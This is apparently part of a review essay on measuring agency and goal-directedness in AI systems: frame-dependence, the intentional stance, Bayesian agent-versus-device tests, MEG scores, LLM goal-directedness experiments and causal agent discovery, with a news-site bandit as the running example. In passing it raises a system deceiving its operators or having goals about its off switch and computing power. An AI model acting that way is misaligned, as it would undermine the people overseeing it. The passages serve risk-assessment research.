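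The wider system can also have a longer horizon. LinUCB cannot trace a slow loss of readers to the misleading headlines it selected, but engineers could do so by comparing return visits over several months, and then change the reward.

At (d), there is a good case for calling the company an agent, but that is little evidence about whether the bandit is one. The company would have much the same goals if editors chose every story by hand, as they traditionally did at the Times.

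A participant in an online debate about tool AI made a similar point with a calculator. A calculator maps inputs to outputs, and nothing outside the calculation affects the answer. One can call it an agent that wants correct sums, but it isn't useful to describe it as having preferences about the outside world. If someone built the calculator into a machine that does pursue some outcome in the world, the calculator by itself would still be a tool, but the machine as a whole would not. The participant thought the same could happen with a tool-like language model, and that a prompt might be enough to turn it into a system with goals. The selection rule at (a) is like the calculator, because its arithmetic stays the same whatever system uses its answers.

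### Why the verdict depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the boundary is only one of four choices behind a verdict on agency. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, approaches the question from reinforcement learning. It defines agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal and breaks it into four properties, drawn largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) and also from *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (Moreno, 2018). An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each property first requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

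Judging a system's individuality requires choosing where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, the boundary could include the whole network or only its last few layers. This choice can change technical quantities such as the optimal policy.

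To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, an observer has to choose which causes to consider. A wall moves when a wrecking ball knocks it over, but the movement comes from the ball and its operator. When an editor pins a story, the site's software displays it, but the editor is more plausibly the source of that action. Formal causal tests also depend on which variables the modeller includes.

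Goals are harder to identify, because every behaviour fits some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no action is better than any other, so this reward is consistent with anything the system does. To rule out such answers, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or attributing a goal only where it helps explain the behaviour.

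The last choice is which changes count as adapting. Suppose the site freezes its coefficients, and the resulting policy shows sport to one reader and politics to another. This policy is adaptive if any response to a different input counts, but not if the mapping from readers to articles has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency can only be measured relative to a frame, so it is not a fixed property that can be read off a system's inputs and outputs alone. They think a basic science of agency, including in reinforcement learning, must take this into account. On this view, whoever draws a reinforcement learning diagram decides what goes in the box marked "agent". They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave for later work a formal definition of frames, a proof, and a method for choosing between frames.

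Abel and colleagues' four arguments are not equally strong. One reply to the argument about individuality is that moving the boundary changes which object is being judged, and it is unsurprising that different objects have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone. The argument about goals is more serious, since two people can agree on the boundary, see all the same behaviour and still disagree about whether the system has a goal.

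Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the conclusion, even though it uses their list. They hold that a genuine agent draws its own boundary and generates its own norms, as a bacterium does when it builds and repairs its membrane and swims towards the food that keeps it alive. A table, pen, computer and lamp form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them. If an agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on forever.

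By this standard the bandit is not an agent at (a) or (b), because engineers decided where the program ends and what counts as a reward. The company comes closer, since it replaces its own staff and has to earn enough to survive. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this kind of account, unlike accounts based on intentions, can establish autonomous agency in groups and in systems that combine people and machines.

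The regress is a problem for a theory of how agency arises. It matters much less in a risk assessment, where the assessors already exist and only have to agree on what they are examining. Self-maintenance is also too strict a test for assessing risk, because a program could deceive its operators without being able to repair itself.

### Whether frames make agency arbitrary

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of someone's perspective instead of the system, and so can't be an objective feature of anything.

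But a claim can be relative to a frame and still be right or wrong within it. If a passenger walks forward through a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed might be 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither is her one true speed, but 50 km/h would be wrong in both frames. Similarly, once people agree on boundary (b), they can find out whether the system shifts towards articles that get more clicks, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which defines agents relative to chosen timescales and ways of grouping a system's states, compares cases only when these choices match.

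Some frames also predict better than others. Suppose editors add an article that turns out to be very popular. An observer who treats the bandit as a fixed rule with today's coefficients has no reason to expect the article's traffic to grow as the clicks come in. An observer who treats it as a learner that seeks clicks will correctly expect this growth. If the engineers change the reward from clicks to reading time a month later, the second observer will start making mistakes, while someone who has been following the engineers' metrics might have seen the change coming. The best frame therefore depends on the question and the period it covers, but it isn't a matter of taste. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, an idea they connect with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They also repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong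 if there can be good reasons to prefer one.

Kagan and colleagues propose a more objective test, based on how a system processes information. They distinguish systems without memory, systems with memory but fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. Only the last group can be agents, though belonging to it isn't enough. For the bandit, at least, the result still depends on how the observer chooses to describe it. The test seems to separate (a) from (b) if the coefficients that determine how the bandit responds to readers count as rules, because learning changes them. But if the coefficients count as a memory and the updating formula as a fixed rule, (b) fails the test.

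### Identifying a language model agent

It is fairly easy to draw the boundaries of a news-site bandit, because engineers know where its code and coefficients are. It is harder for a language model agent, which combines a language model with software for memory, planning and tool use. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that people treat these systems as normal agents without checking that there is one identifiable thing to treat that way. They ask for stated criteria for what the agent is and a way to test whether a given system meets them. An observer should be able to distinguish the agent's effects from those of its environment and other agents. The agent should also remain recognisably the same within and across sessions, and its description and behaviour should be consistent.

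These conditions are hard to meet in practice. Two apparent agents may share a language model and some memories, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure how well a system keeps its identity before, during and after deployment.

They partly attribute the difficulty to randomness, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Thompson sampling is also random and could show different headlines to two identical readers, yet its code and click counts are enough to identify it. Randomness alone is therefore not much of an obstacle. A more serious problem is that a small change in wording can alter a language model agent's goals and plans, which a bandit's ordinary inputs cannot do.

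Researchers can at least state which parts of a system they count as the agent. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) includes the language model and its scaffold in the agent and treats the tools as part of the environment. The scaffold is the software that handles prompts, memory and the choice of tools. Every version of the agent had the same tools, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the model or the scaffold.

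### Choosing a boundary to assess risk

To assess risk, it makes sense to start with a particular harm and work backwards. The system's boundary should include whatever chooses the harmful actions, whatever carries them out, and any process through which the results affect later choices within the time the harm would take to develop. The people whose job is to notice the harm and stop it should stay outside, because we can't sensibly ask whether a system would resist operators who are part of it.

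Suppose an assessor worries that the bandit will favour misleading headlines until readers lose trust in the site. The relevant feedback runs from clicks to coefficients, so (b) is a reasonable boundary, with the engineers outside it as a check. But if the engineers automatically adopt whichever version wins an A/B test, they are no longer a check, and the testing process belongs inside the boundary as an outer selection loop that may carry its own risks. The assessor could decide which side of the boundary the engineers belong on by asking whether they would reject a harmful change that improved the metric.

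*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the system's boundary, the scale of observation and the time span as things an experiment has to specify, since calling something an agent does not determine them. A risk assessor can likewise write down all three before testing, then repeat the judgement with the next larger boundary. If the judgement changes, the assessment should include both results.

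If the boundary is too tight, the assessor misses behaviour that depends on the surrounding parts. Someone who examined only the selection rule would correctly find that it never learns, and might wrongly conclude that the site's recommendations never adapt. People make the same mistake with language models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose designers gave a language model special commands for navigating, editing and testing code. It solved 12.5% of the problems in a software benchmark at the first attempt, a score that reflects both the model and the surrounding software. Its designers argued that the choice of commands strongly affected its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against asking a model what it would do and inferring how an agent built on it will behave, since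 the agent's inputs are much larger and more complex than a questionnaire, though the paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.

A boundary that is too wide causes different mistakes. *The Missing Variable* (2025), a paper on evaluating risk, defines a socio-technical system as including human operators, organisational structures, work processes and even the external environment. This is useful for finding hazards, because an accident can start in any of them. But if the environment is part of the system, the system has nothing outside it to act on, and the question of whether it is an agent has no clear meaning.

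Drawing the boundary around the company is a milder version of this mistake. An assessor might attribute the company's interest in subscription prices to the bandit, which has no representation of prices. The assessor could also overlook a conflict between the bandit and the engineers, since both would be inside the boundary. Even if the assessor correctly found that the company pursues profit, the engineers still wouldn't know whether the bandit would find a way around a limit on misleading headlines.

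## Testing whether a goal predicts the system's behaviour

After fixing the system's boundary, an assessor can watch what the system does and ask whether a goal helps to predict it. This test comes from Dennett. In what he calls the physical stance, people use the laws of physics to predict, for example, where a stone will land. In the design stance, they predict an alarm clock from what its makers built it to do. In the intentional stance, they treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. They predict that a dog will go for an unattended plate, for example, by supposing that it wants food and believes there is some on the plate. On this view, it makes sense to treat a system as an agent when the intentional stance predicts it better than the alternatives do. Dennett thought that a system this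 method predicts well has real beliefs, whether or not anyone can find them inside it. He wrote in 1981 that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three kinds of system that Dennett used as examples. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, which would still need explaining if we said the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Among game-playing programs, AlphaGo's policy network is a strong case for the intentional stance. It plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short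 and predicts its behaviour well.

A headline bandit is close to the thermostat. UCB1's rule takes one line to state, and so does the goal of getting clicks.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They define a device as any rule that maps what has happened so far to probabilities for the next output. They describe an agent by a utility function u, and assume that at each step it takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The best actions have the highest expected total utility, with later utility counting for less.

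Let h be the record of a system's inputs and outputs. The two hypotheses give the outputs in h these probabilities:

M_d(h) = Σ w_d × d(h)  (devices)

M_g(h) = Σ w_u × π_u(h)  (agents)

Here d(h) is the probability that device d would produce those outputs, given the inputs, and w_d is the weight that d has before any evidence. Similarly, π_u(h) is the probability that an agent with utility function u would produce them, averaged over all values of ε, and w_u is the weight of u. The weights on each side add up to 1. Starting from even odds between the two sides, Bayes' rule gives

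P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h)).

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis covered every rule that picks a direction from the last move and the kind of cell in front. There are hundreds of trillions of such rules, even counting only those without randomness. The table gives the surprise for each hypothesis, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's moves, measured in nats. Each nat of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis with lower surprise by about 2.7.

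| What the triangle did | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

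The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it contains many more moves and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. Neither hypothesis predicts the random moves well. Guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have given a surprise of 138.6, slightly lower than under either hypothesis.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent hypothesis with a single fixed goal had a surprise of 92.1, compared with 64.5 for the devices, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the surprise of the agent hypothesis fell to 30.3, well below that of the devices. The agent hypothesis might also have predicted the wall-follower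 better if the list of goals had included "avoid walls". Orseau and colleagues think the wall-follower stops looking like an agent once someone states the simple rule behind it. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test the "avoid walls" goal.

### Ten decisions by a bandit

Suppose a program chooses between two headlines ten times, and in nine of the ten cases it shows the one that better serves the goal of getting clicks. An agent hypothesis gives that choice a probability of 0.9 each time, and a coin-flip device gives it 0.5. The probabilities of the whole sequence are

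agent: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

coin flip: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The first is about 40 times the second. An observer who started with even odds should now assign a probability of about 0.975 to the program being an agent.

But a coin flip is a very weak rival. Suppose a second device hypothesis contains the bandit rule and also gives the observed choice a probability of 0.9 in the nine cases and 0.1 in the tenth. It gives the sequence the same probability as the agent hypothesis, 0.0387, so the evidence no longer favours the agent, and the odds between the two stay as they were before the test. Collecting more decisions won't help as long as both hypotheses keep making the same predictions. If the observer splits the device side equally between the coin flip and the bandit rule, the agent side ends up ahead by about 2 to 1, but only because the bandit rule was given just half of the device side's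 weight.

In this case, the formulas from Orseau and colleagues' simpler trials give even odds from the start. Their devices have an adjustable probability for each situation, so a record of mostly first-headline picks raises a device's probability of picking the first headline again. If all ten decisions occur in the same situation and there is one candidate goal, both formulas give the sequence a probability of 1/110.

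The agent hypothesis gains an advantage when one goal explains choices in many different situations. Suppose the ten decisions involve ten kinds of reader, with a different headline best for each kind. The agent formula still gives the record a probability of 1/110, because a single goal covers all the readers. The device formula treats each kind of reader separately and has no earlier data on any of them, so it gives each choice a probability of 1/2 and the whole record 1/1,024. The odds are then about 9 to 1 for the agent. A contextual bandit could produce the same record, and adding its rule to the list of devices would remove the advantage again.

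### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett but gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one has cheese, and moves left or right.

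To score the mouse, we need to know how something that wants cheese would behave, and it may want cheese without being good at getting it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

p_β(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′)),

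where p_β(d) is the probability of choosing option d, U(d) is the expected utility of d given what the system has observed, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. When there are several decisions in a row, U(d) also includes the value of the later decisions, which the formula treats as equally imperfect. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

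MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln p_β(D) − ln(1/k) ) ].

D is the option the system chooses at a decision, and k is the number of options it has at that decision. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system does when it follows π. The second logarithm is the score of a random guess.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, for which they calculate 0.19 nats. For a system that makes the goal-serving choice 90% of the time, the best fit is the β that gives that choice a probability of 0.9. The average of ln p_β(D) is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325, while random guessing between two options gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The difference is 0.368 nats per decision. Over ten decisions this is 3.68 nats, or odds of about 40 to 1, the same as in the first Bayesian comparison, because both calculations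 compare the goal's predictions with a coin flip's.

The score is zero if the system chooses at random or cannot affect the utility. For one choice between two options, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues describe another version of the measure that would make this mouse's score negative.

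When the goal is unknown, the method is to search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. This method and the one for a known goal were both tested in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge, and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards the cliff. As the share of random moves in the policy rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the real reward fell from 2.4 nats to almost zero. The score for the best-fitting utility function, found using a small neural network, fell from 26.1 nats to 0.09.

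A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for.

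MEG doesn't compare the goal with a rival explanation that treats the system as a device. A bandit, a planner and a fixed rule get the same score if they all make the choice that serves the goal 90% of the time in the same situations. This is reasonable for someone who only wants predictions, but a high score doesn't mean that the goal is the best explanation.

### Whether some goal fits everything

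The main objection to tests of this kind is that every behaviour is ideal for some utility function, as the broken thermostat illustrated. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Karnofsky granted that some utility function would match whatever Google Maps did, as one would for anything else that acts, but he denied that the program was built around maximising one.

Shah argued the point at length in a debate about coherence arguments. These arguments start from losses like those of the news site that pays a fee for every step round a circle, and conclude that a capable system will avoid them by maximising expected utility. Shah replied that this conclusion rules nothing out. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches. Its twitching is optimal if its utility function rates that exact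 history above every other, a construction that the group also describes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment calls this argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly right, but considers the issue more complex than he suggested.

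Shah's argument rules out any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. One reply is to penalise complicated goals. Suppose someone explains the ten headline decisions by a desire to show exactly that sequence of headlines. This goal gives the record a probability of 1. But there are 1,024 possible sequences, and we had no reason to favour any of them before seeing the record, so each such goal gets a weight of 1/1,024. Multiplying the weight by the fit gives 1/1,024, the same as for the coin flip. By contrast, the goal of getting clicks, which anyone could have proposed in advance, still gives the record a probability of 0.0387.

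Orseau and colleagues describe a general version of this penalty, in which a description that takes ℓ bits to write gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ. However, a device can always imitate an agent by including a program that works out the best action for a goal. That program has a fixed length, so if computing time isn't penalised, no amount of evidence can favour the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for slow computation. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the computation its planning requires, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

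MacDermott and colleagues instead let the utility function depend only on the effects of the system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If it could depend on the actions themselves, every policy without randomness would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

The other reply is to require predictions in new situations. A desire for one sequence of ten headlines implies nothing about the eleventh decision, but we can derive a prediction from the goal of getting clicks, and that prediction could be wrong. MEG alone doesn't require this, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal can predict well there and fail elsewhere, and suggest that interventions might separate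 true goals from spurious ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such repair can make the measurement objective. In one of their cases, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random gets the mouse as much cheese as any other policy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. These cases are weaker objections than they seem, because MEG scores them correctly. If every policy has the same expected utility, the only policy left in MEG's comparison is the random one, and the score is zero. Zero is the right score because the behaviour provides no evidence about the goal.

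Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same run. An experimenter can separate two of these goals by swapping the cheese for other food, but there will always be finer distinctions to test. They also point out that when two mice watch each other, each one's best move depends on its guess about the other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is probably right, but an assessor who wants to know whether a program will seek clicks or subscriptions can still compare a model of each goal to see which fits better.

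### Measurements in language models

The intentional stance is harder to apply to a language model than to an animal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that an observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. We can safely assume that animals want food, safety and mates, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, so researchers have tried to establish one in order to measure the other.

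Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models a goal and measured how far they used their abilities to pursue it. Shah is one of the co-authors. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result that the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm and the model averages 17 cm, its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by doing its best.

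To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and then simulated a model that combined them. The models they tested were given three, four or five blocks of unknown height and could measure each block as often as they liked, with a typical error of 10%. Besides the tower task, other tasks required them to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build the towers despite random disturbances, or to do all of this together. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

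Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then took none. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach a full score.

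These results are from spring 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that a model might cut its measurements short because it is pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such competing tendencies. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on 300 grids that varied in size and wall density, ten times each. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the goal predicted the model's behaviour in the altered layouts about as well as in the originals.

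Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On another set of grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The goal in the prompt therefore explains most of the model's moves, and an attraction to keys explains many of the rest. The researchers suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

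A wrong move may also come from a false belief. Arghal and colleagues used a second network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. However, the map was rough, and this method examines the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested beliefs by stating the payoffs in the prompt. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each case came with 16 questions. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision under stated conditions, such as acting only if the probability is above one third, treating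 a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or taking a bet at odds of 2 to 1. A rational agent would make the same decision under all three of these conditions.

If a model has a stable belief about a case, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, requiring that a higher z always make acting more likely. Without some restriction, one number could encode any set of answers, which is the same problem as with made-up utility functions. For highly capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. When Smolin and Wilder tested a type of decision and an area that they had not used to fit the method, the predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

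This is good evidence that the intentional stance works for capable models on questions of this kind, including in new situations. It is stronger evidence for ascribing beliefs to them than for ascribing goals, because the researchers supplied the payoffs.

### A bandit inside its task and outside it

Within its task, a bandit that chooses headlines passes the basic test, because assuming that it aims for clicks predicts its choices much better than a coin flip does. The same assumption also predicts that it will shift towards a better headline. This gives an editor who has never seen the code a good reason to think of the program as wanting clicks.

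An engineer who has the code can usually predict a bandit's choices better from its rule than from a goal. UCB1 involves no randomness once every arm has had its first pull, so its rule predicts each later choice with certainty. If an agent hypothesis gives nine choices a probability of 0.9 and the tenth 0.1, the evidence from those ten decisions favours the rule by about 26 to 1. At that rate, the rule gains about 470 bits in a thousand decisions, enough to make up for a description 470 bits longer than the goal's. A goal of getting only the next click also fails to explain the earlier example, in which UCB1 would pull the arm with the lower average 29 times in a row. An observer could add a desire for information, but to match every choice, that desire would have to equal UCB1's bonus, and the two hypotheses would then differ only in wording. With Thompson sampling, the rule predicts only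 probabilities, so its advantage is smaller.

A careless test for goals outside the task can find goals the system doesn't have. Suppose misleading headlines get more clicks but make readers less likely to return, and the bandit shows the misleading one 90% of the time. A utility function that rewards driving readers away then scores 0.368 nats per decision, the same as one that rewards clicks. To separate the two, the assessor could add an equal number of articles for which the honest headline gets more clicks. If the bandit still picks the headline that gets more clicks 90% of the time, the score for clicks stays at 0.368. But the bandit now shows misleading headlines half the time overall, so the score for driving readers away falls to zero.

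MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that makes longer-term goals easier to test for. If the bandit's choices affect next month's readership only through tomorrow's, its score for next month's readership can't be higher than its score for tomorrow's, when each is calculated with the utility function that fits best. So if tomorrow's score is zero, next month's is too, and the assessor doesn't have to wait a month to measure it.

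The bandit also scores zero for the goals of keeping itself switched on and gaining more computing power, as long as no headline affects either. A far more capable system limited to the same headlines would get the same score, because its choices couldn't affect either outcome. The score therefore doesn't show what such a system would do if one of its options affected its off switch.

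## Testing whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change

Suppose one program shows headline A because A has been getting the most clicks, and another because a programmer wrote "always show A" into the code. As long as A stays the most popular, an observer who only watches will see the same choices from both. To tell the programs apart, the observer can make A unpopular and see which one stops showing it.

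*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water. The rock is also an objection to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which uses only what a system actually does and so could classify a lucky fit as the pursuit of a goal.

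### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as which headline the site shows or whether a reader clicks. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even if everything else is held fixed. Clicks and subscriptions might both rise on days with big news, but that alone doesn't justify an arrow between them. Someone has to set one of them deliberately, which is called an intervention, and check whether the other changes.

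In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

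This graph doesn't show why the mouse goes right. To show that, we add a mechanism variable for each original variable, specifying how the original depends on the variables that point to it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The result is a mechanised causal graph, which can have arrows between mechanisms. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that knows about the ice will switch. So there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. It runs in the opposite direction to the arrow from D to X because the consequences of the choice shape the policy.

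Intervening on a mechanism is different from intervening on an ordinary variable. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes its position but not its policy. Changing the ice for all trials gives the mouse a chance to learn and adapt. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) similarly distinguishes interventions made before players choose their policies from those made after. A test for adaptation needs a lasting change that the system can find out about.

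### How to find the decisions and goals

The procedure for finding agents has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, and find a way to measure and set each variable and its mechanism.
2. Take each pair of variables in turn. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it ever does, draw an arrow.
3. Take each arrow between mechanisms, say from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Stop W from affecting anything else and repeat the experiment. If V's mechanism still responds, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
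4. Now stop V from affecting anything. If its mechanism no longer responds, it was responding because of V's consequences.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the decision aims at. Decisions and utilities joined by such arrows belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy passes both checks. The cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so step 3 makes no difference, and the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is if its choice stopped affecting its position. The arrow from the ice fails at step 3, because the mouse would stop responding to the ice if it were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stood. So the procedure finds one agent, which makes one decision, wants cheese, and cares about its position only as a means to get the cheese.

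The procedure takes many experiments. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, the paper's first author, zac_kenton (2022), estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but ruling out an arrow with the procedure as written requires trying every combination of settings for the other variables. With 20 variables that have two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 combinations for each pair. Faster methods exist, though they usually need more assumptions.

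Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utilities, and different agents' decisions and utilities form separate groups.
- Agents always choose the policy with the highest expected utility, whatever the experimenter changes.
- They always break ties in the same way, so they never switch without a reason.
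- Only decisions have mechanisms that pass both checks.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The fourth assumption is strong because it rules out in advance anything that responds like a decision without being one. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones. The later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, by Kenton et al., qualifies the original abstract's claim by adding that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

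### Adaptation during design and training

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting frozen policy generally isn't.

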